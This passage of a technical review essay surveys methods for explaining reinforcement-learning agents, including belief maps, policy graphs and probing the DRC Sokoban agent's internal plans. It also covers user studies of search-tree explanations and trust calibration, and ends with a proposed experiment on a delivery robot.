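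The size of a full belief map is another problem. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so there are 3,000 Q-values, but a full belief map has 9 million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest tracking a few human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess. Someone would have to choose those concepts in advance, as with the named variables in StarCraft.

### What the impossibility result leaves open

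The proof is about recovering expected outcomes from values. Yau and colleagues say that they don't try to understand the computations inside the agent, so at least three other sources of information remain.

A simulator is the most obvious. In the example with two paths, running the trained agent once would show which path it takes. However, a simulator shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. When the badly trained blackjack agent takes another card in a simulation, it goes bust at the normal rate, and the fear that made it so cautious doesn't show up anywhere. (A simulation can also be too definite. The agent with the pole sees only a rounded version of the pole's position and speed, so its belief map was much more spread out than the single trajectory in the simulation.)

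An engineer can do better with stored experience. If she has a complete log of the training steps in their original order, the initial values and a record of how the agent broke ties, she can repeat every update with a belief map attached and get the map the agent would have had. So the information does have to be saved during training, as Yau and colleagues say, but the decision to build a belief map can come later. Many agents keep only their most recent transitions, from which she could only approximate the map.

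The third source is the network's internal representations. A table of Q-values has none, so we can't use the example to learn what a deep network might contain.

### Models fitted from outside

Some researchers fit a separate model to an agent that has none. Madumal and colleagues explain actions with a causal model whose structure a person defines by hand, while Yu and colleagues learn the structure from data. In 2022, Finkelstein and co-authors proposed explaining behaviour with model transforms, which are changes to a formal description of the environment. Their program searches for a change that would make the agent behave as the person expected, and presents it as the explanation. If the person expected the robot to take the long corridor, the change might be that the short corridor is blocked more often.

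The method in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) needs even less access to the agent. It uses observations of the agent from outside, without its program or reward function. A person first chooses simple descriptions for the states, such as "at the junction with a parcel". A program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each described state and records which state follows. The result is a graph of the agent's behaviour together with its surroundings.

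Next, the person suggests goals the agent might have, and the program uses the graph to calculate how strongly the agent seems to be pursuing each one at any moment. The program can then answer "What do you want to do now?" with "deliver soup" and say how the agent is likely to do it.

Such forecasts can be very good. In earlier work, substitute agents built from policy graphs behaved much like the originals. But the forecast comes from the graph rather than from the agent. Suppose an observer watches the model-free robot only after the builders have moved in. Her graph correctly shows that the robot enters the short corridor and finds it blocked half the time. The robot keeps going that way because it still has its old value of 6.4. Her graph is accurate about the corridor but makes the robot's choice look foolish, whereas a belief map would still show the 10% estimate that explains it.

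More observation would not entirely fix this, because two robots that behave identically for different reasons produce the same graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous, but defend it as practical because people do it constantly. That seems reasonable for a nurse who wants to know when her parcel will arrive, but an engineer who has to repair the robot needs to know what it learned.

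### Plans inside a network without a model

A network may also learn to plan without being given a model. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free agent called DRC in 2019. Its network runs three layers three times before every move, and its memory is laid out like the puzzle, with a set of numbers for each square. It solves more puzzles if it has to wait for a few steps at the start, which looks like planning but might have another cause. Bush and colleagues call it planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

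They first trained linear probes on the network's numbers for each square. The probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the puzzle. Li and colleagues regard this comparison as essential. If an equally simple probe can read something directly from the input, finding it inside the network doesn't show that the network learned it.

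The researchers then drew the decoded directions as arrows on the grid. The arrows formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one later replaced it. When the agent had to wait five steps, the decoded plans became better at predicting what it eventually did.

Finally, they tried to change the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, much like the robot's two corridors. Without interference, the agent took the short one. The researchers then altered the network's memory, adding the signal for "never" to squares on the short route and a signal for the right direction at the start of the long one. They tested 200 puzzles of each type and counted how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route:

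| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same with random signals | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Make the agent push a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same with random signals | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route. Their intervention is closer to changing one prediction inside a planner than the experiments that removed whole parts of MuZero were. But they mostly changed which way the agent planned to go, and didn't, for instance, make it predict a wall where there was none.

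### Plans that predict actions without causing them

A probe can also find information that the agent hardly uses. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured how well their probes predicted the future and how often changing the decoded information changed the agent's action. The first column below is an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions and is 100 for a perfect probe. In the last column, an intervention counts as successful if at least one alternative worked, because the agent often resisted pushes that would get a box stuck.

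| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Changed the action, on average | Changed the action, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Where the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A display that predicted the agent's next box would be right fairly often, and people would probably trust it. But changing this information rarely changed what the agent did. The display would therefore often predict the agent's behavior without faithfully explaining it, roughly the opposite of the robot's outdated 90%, which was a faithful explanation but a wrong prediction.

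The second row seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who steered the agent's walking in more than 90% of their puzzles. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent's own path matters only while it isn't pushing a box, and in the puzzles Bush and colleagues designed, it had to walk some distance before it reached any boxes.

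The 2025 study also did not use probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected them all by hand and found that 59 represent paths. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will move right. When the researchers wiped the path channels' memory of earlier steps, the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. Changing the numbers in the box channels altered the agent's action in 86.3% of cases.

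Taufeeque and colleagues could also describe how the network builds a route. Some of its weights copy a path one square further in the channel's direction, so "right" on one square spreads to the next square on the right. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop the path, then travel back along it and erase the dead end. The researchers regard these weights as part of a learned transition model because the weights represent where each move leads.

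In a puzzle from Yau and colleagues, a box could reach its target by two equally good routes. Both routes appeared in the channels at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes remained. Anyone reading the channels could see which route would remain, which the value of the starting position couldn't have shown.

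The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses the alternative. Every move in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so most people would accept that the agent chooses the shorter route to avoid this penalty, but the researchers found no sign of the penalty in the path channels. They used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the agent take the longer route. "It expected a higher reward from the shorter route" would therefore be an unfaithful explanation of this agent, although it would be correct for an ordinary planner.

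It is less certain whether DRC searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compares several complete plans by their value, though they had low confidence in this result. The later study found competing routes, and path channels that behave somewhat like Q-values.

It is also unclear how far these findings extend. The 2025 results held up in four more training runs, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a small version of Pacman and in a different type of network. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. DRC's memory matches the squares of the puzzle, which makes its plans unusually easy to find, but the researchers still could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Sokoban involves no chance, so these studies don't show how such a network would represent a corridor that is open 90% of the time.

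### Must a capable agent contain a model?

*General agents contain world models* approaches the question mathematically. *General agents contain world models* (2025) claims to prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its designers gave it. The proof rests on several premises:

- The agent sees the full state of the environment, and the environment has the Markov property.
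- The number of states is finite, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals, such as steering the environment into a particular state, and its policy depends on the goal.
- Over a large and varied set of goals, some with many steps, its performance stays within a fixed limit of the best possible.

We can then recover the model by giving the agent many goals and watching its choices. For example, suppose the delivery robot must choose between two goals for its next 100 trips into the short corridor. It can aim to find the corridor open at least k times, or fewer than k times. If the corridor is open 90% of the time, a capable robot should choose the first goal when k is 90 or less and the second when k is higher, so we can infer the 90% from the value of k at which it switches.

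The recovered model's error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of reasoning steps the goals require, so halving the error takes goals with four times as many steps. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to less general agents and, as its title indicates, relaxes the first premise.

This proof doesn't contradict Yau and colleagues, because they considered what can be learned from the values of an agent with one task, whereas the proof uses an agent's choices across many tasks. The proof resembles the result by Grimm and colleagues that the more policies and values a value-equivalent model has to support, the fewer ways it can be wrong. It doesn't apply to the delivery robot, which has only one task.

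For explanation, the harder problem is deciding what it means for an agent to "contain" a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous. In the proof, an agent contains a model if its policy holds enough information to reconstruct one. Li and colleagues also require that a simple function can read the model from the network's internal state. They don't accept perfect behaviour as evidence of a model, because a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a huge lookup table without having anything they would call a model of the game.

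Unlike the observer with the policy graph, an engineer who reconstructed the 90% from the robot's choices would get the robot's own figure, even if the building had changed. But she still wouldn't know whether the robot uses anything like that number at the junction. To find out, she would have to find the number in the network, change it, and see whether the robot's choice changed.

### How far the distinction holds

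The labels "model-based" and "model-free" don't reliably indicate whether an agent's plans explain its actions. DreamerV3 has an environment model and a decoder, but the rollouts an engineer could display have no influence on its next action. DRC has neither a model nor a decoder, yet changing the plan in its memory changes its route. DRC's plan is also easier to read than MuZero's latent states, because its channels correspond to directions and squares.

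The distinction between model-based and model-free agents is much clearer in the questions a person can ask. An environment model accepts any sequence of actions, including one the agent would never choose, and predicts the reward for each step. A belief map predicts only what happens if the agent follows its own policy after the first action, and DRC's channels show only the routes the network is evaluating.

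Explaining a model-free agent also takes more work. The designers of a model-based agent know where its predictions are, whereas researchers needed several studies and a lot of manual inspection to find the plans of DRC, one kind of network, in one puzzle. Anyone who wants a model-free robot to report its expectations would do better to prepare before training, by splitting the reward, adding a belief map or at least keeping a complete log.

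## Do planned trajectories help people understand an agent?

A display can list exactly what the robot predicted and still mean nothing to the nurse who reads it. Only experiments with people can show whether plans help, and the answer depends on what the researchers measure. Their studies look at four main outcomes:

- Can people predict the agent's next action? A nurse who has seen the robot's plans should be able to tell which way it will turn.
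- Can they find its faults? An engineer should notice that the 90% is out of date.
- Do they trust it to the right degree? A hospital manager should leave the robot alone where it does well and overrule it where it doesn't.
- Are they satisfied? People rate the explanation themselves, for instance on how clear it was.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simple prediction test in which people see a state and an explanation, then pick the agent's next action from a list. It also proposes asking them what the agent's goal is, because an agent may take thousands of actions, and explanations of single actions may not reveal that goal.

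In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to identify which goal a Pacman agent was pursuing. How easy they found the task did not correlate with how often they were right, and the explanations led them to overestimate their ability. Satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for the other three outcomes.

### Five insiders and 13 lost games

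In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed account of people looking for faults in a planner's reasoning. Their agent plays Tug of War, a two-player game they built inside StarCraft II. Each player has a base in each of the map's two lanes. Every 30 seconds, the players buy buildings, which produce soldiers that automatically march down the lane and fight. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

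Before each round, the agent searches two rounds ahead. One network picks promising actions, a second predicts the state 30 seconds later, and a third estimates the chance of winning from there. The agent combines 20 of its own actions with 10 of the opponent's, which gives 200 predicted states after one round. For each of these states, it then combines 5 of its actions with 3 of the opponent's, which gives 3,000 states after two rounds. The agent assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the agent, and picks the action with the best result under that assumption.

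People can read these states because the designers described them by hand. Each state lists the health of the bases, the money and buildings, and how many soldiers of each type are in each quarter of a lane. The display first shows the best line of play, and the user can open other branches.

Three of the system's main software developers and two designers of the agent spent about four hours looking for flaws together. They drew on 13 games that the agent had lost. Early decisions told them little, because nearly every action had the same estimated chance of winning. They concentrated on moments just before this estimate suddenly dropped, and on decisions where it differed a lot between actions. The flaws they found included:

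- A badly damaged base had more health in the next predicted state, although bases can't recover in this game.
- The opponent had two soldiers of a type called immortals, but no building that could produce them.
- The agent's base had almost no health left, so the game should have been over, but the search continued for another round and gave the agent some chance of winning.
- Two almost identical futures led to opposite forecasts about which enemy base the agent would destroy.

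The team then wrote a script to look for recovering bases in every search tree from 6 lost games. In 4 of those games, shortly before it lost, the agent had predicted that a base would recover, sometimes by more than 10%.

A person who knows that bases don't heal can spot these errors without judging whether the agent's move was good, which is difficult when the agent plays better than most people. A Q-value of 0.8 can also be wrong, but it can't visibly break a rule of the game. The script also shows how one odd prediction can lead to a systematic check.

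The study is much weaker evidence that the display caused the discoveries. The five people had built the system, and the study had no control group. They might have found the same errors in four hours by comparing the network's predictions with recorded games. They also looked only at defeats, and didn't establish that the errors caused those defeats. Lam and colleagues suggest training the agent more on situations with weak bases, but don't report retraining it.

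They also warn that the approach depends on the readable states. Even with these, they say, searching such a tree without guidance is like looking for a needle in a haystack.

### Students with a deep tree and a shallow one

The same research group at Oregon State University also tested people who had not built the agent. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 22 students to one of two versions of the display. The students all knew strategy games but had not studied AI. They watched the agent win a game of Tug of War and examined seven of its decisions.

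One group could explore the tree two rounds deep. The other saw only the current state and the candidate actions, each with a single value, which is the information a basic model-free agent could provide. The same agent made the decisions in both cases, so both groups were explaining the same behaviour.

The researchers then counted the students' written remarks that clearly drew on the explanation:

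| Type of remark | Deep tree | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| Observations about what the display showed | 23 | 7 |
| Conclusions about how the agent reasons | 16 | 9 |
| Reports of a fault or of something confusing | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 20 |

Ten of the 11 students with the deep tree made at least one such remark, compared with 5 of the 11 who saw only values.

The groups also reported different kinds of faults. Students who saw only values disagreed with the agent's strategy, asking for example why it hadn't spent all its money. Some students who saw the deep tree identified a specific wrong prediction. One noted that the agent had prepared for an attack in the bottom lane, but the attack came in the top lane.

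This is encouraging for planning, but the students' remarks may have been wrong, and Dodge and colleagues say their task reveals little or nothing about how accurate the students' understanding was. They consider the groups too small for statistical comparison. The deep tree also gave people more to write about, so some of the difference may come from the amount of information rather than its kind.

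The shallow display was also a weak baseline because it had no reward decomposition, saliency map or belief map. The comparison therefore measures how much a plan adds to bare values, but not how a plan compares with a good model-free explanation.

Fifteen students rated their workload. With the deep tree, their median ratings were lower for mental demand (11 compared with 14.5) and effort (13 compared with 15.5), but higher for frustration (9 compared with 3). With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

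An earlier study in the same paper, in which 11 students worked with trees on paper, found a problem specific to plans. Several students became certain that the agent had a long-term strategy, such as destroying the enemy's bottom base. The tree showed the agent's planning faithfully, but the agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the tree couldn't have shown such a strategy.

### What people learn from reward bars

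Explanations of model-free agents have been tested in a larger study. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course to watch a model-free agent control a tank that had to attack one of four targets at each turn. The agent had learned separate Q-values for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or a friendly one. One group saw these values as bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and the control group saw neither.

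Participants predicted the agent's choice at each of 14 decisions, then saw what it did. Everyone except the control group also saw an explanation. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The effect of saliency maps was weaker and was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

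People can apparently learn to describe an agent better without learning to predict it reliably. Participants' success at predicting the agent varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed any sign of improving with practice.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, also found a real fault in the agent. It expected penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned its values while still making random exploratory moves, so those values included penalties for mistakes it no longer made. A model-free explanation can therefore expose a false expectation, although most people who saw the bars missed it.

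In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, which summarizes this line of research, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues speculate that people struggled because the agent had no coherent model for them to understand. They moved to a model-based agent for this reason. But they also changed the game, the display and the way they measured understanding, so comparing the two studies can't test the idea.

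### Errors in plain sight

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether people could find errors in an agent's search trees. They gave 65 experienced players of strategy games the same trees from the game Tug of War. The trees contained ten errors, five in each of two decisions. Half were impossible states, such as two immortals when the only building could have produced just one. The other half were wrong estimates of the chance of winning.

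A coin toss determined which participants also went through an after-action review, a procedure the US Army developed for discussing training exercises. The 33 people in this group had to write down what the agent did, why they thought it did so and what they would change. They worked through the tree row by row and could label the problems they found. The other 32 described what the agent did and then searched the tree in any way they liked.

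| Average per person | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Score for finding the 10 errors | 23% | 8% |
| Score for reporting only real errors | 18% | 12% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The paper's summary describes people with the review as almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but this figure is an odds ratio. Their score for finding errors was about three times as high.

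Both groups saw the same plans, so the experiment shows that the review helps but doesn't test whether the plans do. Without the review, people missed most of the errors, even though the researchers had cut the display down to 5 of the 20 actions, made sure that it contained every error, and exaggerated the errors that people in a pilot study had rarely found. Participants had also been told that the agent would lose. Khanna and colleagues think the time limit, at most 40 minutes per decision, probably contributed to the low scores.

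People who used the review scored 26% on impossible states and 21% on wrong estimates. Several of the wrong estimates were very different from the estimate in a nearly identical row, so a person could find the error by comparing rows without knowing where either number came from. This may explain why the two scores were close, even though a bare number might seem much harder to check than a predicted state.

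The review group spent significantly more time on the task, but the researchers found no significant difference in reported workload.

With large trees, people may also never open the branch that matters. Of the 21 students whose screens Dodge and colleagues could analyse, 10 only moved around the display or zoomed in, so they saw only what the designers had chosen to show first. Others wanted to see the actions the agent considered worst, or every action that would spend all its money, but the display had no simple way to request these.

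Several newer tools try to reduce the searching. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues) adds visual analysis to the after-action review so that it can handle more complex environments. *ASQ-IT* (2023) lets people query an agent's behaviour instead of watching a fixed summary. In one test, participants had to work out what made a simulated driver start trying to hit other cars, but only 8 people used the tool and only 5 watched summaries. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) combines video replays with a language model that answers questions about the agent. Such answers need checking, since the language model that Lu and colleagues tested gave two different risks for the same move.

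### Trust in an agent that is wrong

An explanation can make people more confident without improving their understanding. *ACTER* (2024) generates alternative sequences of actions that would have prevented a failure, much like the rollout for a foil. In its user study, people saw a simulated car crash on a highway. One group learned which earlier action the car should have changed and what it should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. The first group then identified the correct action in 42.59% of cases and the second in 42.22%. Yet people reported significantly higher confidence in their understanding after seeing the full explanations (p = 0.0342).

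Plans could well have the same effect because they are specific and look like forecasts. The optimizer's curse adds to the risk by making the chosen plan look better than it is.

Many studies can't detect misplaced trust because they treat more trust as a success. For example, Singh and colleagues predicted that their generated images would raise trust, even though the agents they showed had all failed. To measure whether people trust an agent to the right degree, researchers need one agent that deserves trust and one that doesn't. Suppose people with one display follow the good agent's choices 90% of the time and the bad agent's 85% of the time, while people with another display follow them 70% and 20% of the time. The first display produces more trust, but the second helps people much more in deciding when to trust an agent.

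No published study appears to have done this with planned trajectories by showing people plans from both an accurate and an inaccurate model.

### An experiment that would settle it

Also, no study seems to have compared a model-based agent's plans with the best available explanation of a model-free agent on the same task. The comparison by Dodge and colleagues comes closest, but both of its displays came from one planner. A proper test could build on the delivery robot case.

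The researchers would train two robots in the original building, one that plans at the junction and one that is model-free, and then stop their learning. Both would take the short corridor, and both would keep doing so after the builders moved in, so they would perform equally well in either building. (In a larger task, two agents with the same average score may behave differently, so the researchers would have to pick situations in which both choose the same action.)

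Participants would see one of three displays:

- The planner's two rollouts, with their probabilities and rewards.
- The model-free robot's rewards split by type, a saliency map and its belief map.
- Recordings of earlier trips that take about as long to study, to check whether any extra information would help as much.

Half of each group would deal with the original building and half with the changed one. Everyone would also see ten recent trips, with the short corridor open on nine in the original building and five in the changed one.

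All participants would answer the same questions. They would predict which way the robot turns at several new junctions. They would also say what, if anything, the robot expects that isn't true, and could answer "nothing" or "can't tell". *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) offered a similar opt-out when it asked people which of two agents had a malfunction.

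Next, they would decide for each of ten parcels whether to let the robot choose or send the robot down the long corridor. Letting it choose earns 6.4 on average in the original building and 4 in the changed one, while the long corridor always earns 5. The researchers can therefore score trust by how much each decision earns. Questions about satisfaction would come last.

If people who saw the planner's display overruled the robot only in the changed building, the plans would have helped them trust it to the right degree. If they let the robot choose in both buildings, the plans would have persuaded them to trust it without helping them judge when they should.

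The model-free display might do just as well on this fault. Its belief map shows the same outdated 10% chance of a blockage, and its reward bars show an expected detour penalty of 0.6 per trip, while the penalty on recent trips in the changed building averaged 3. Planning should have a clearer advantage when people ask about a route the robot would never choose, since they can't answer that from a belief map. The test should therefore include such questions, some of them about routes where the planner's predictions are wrong.

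The study would have to be much larger than most earlier ones. It would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of people who find the fault, at the usual 5% significance level. Three displays and two buildings make six groups, or about 540 people in total.
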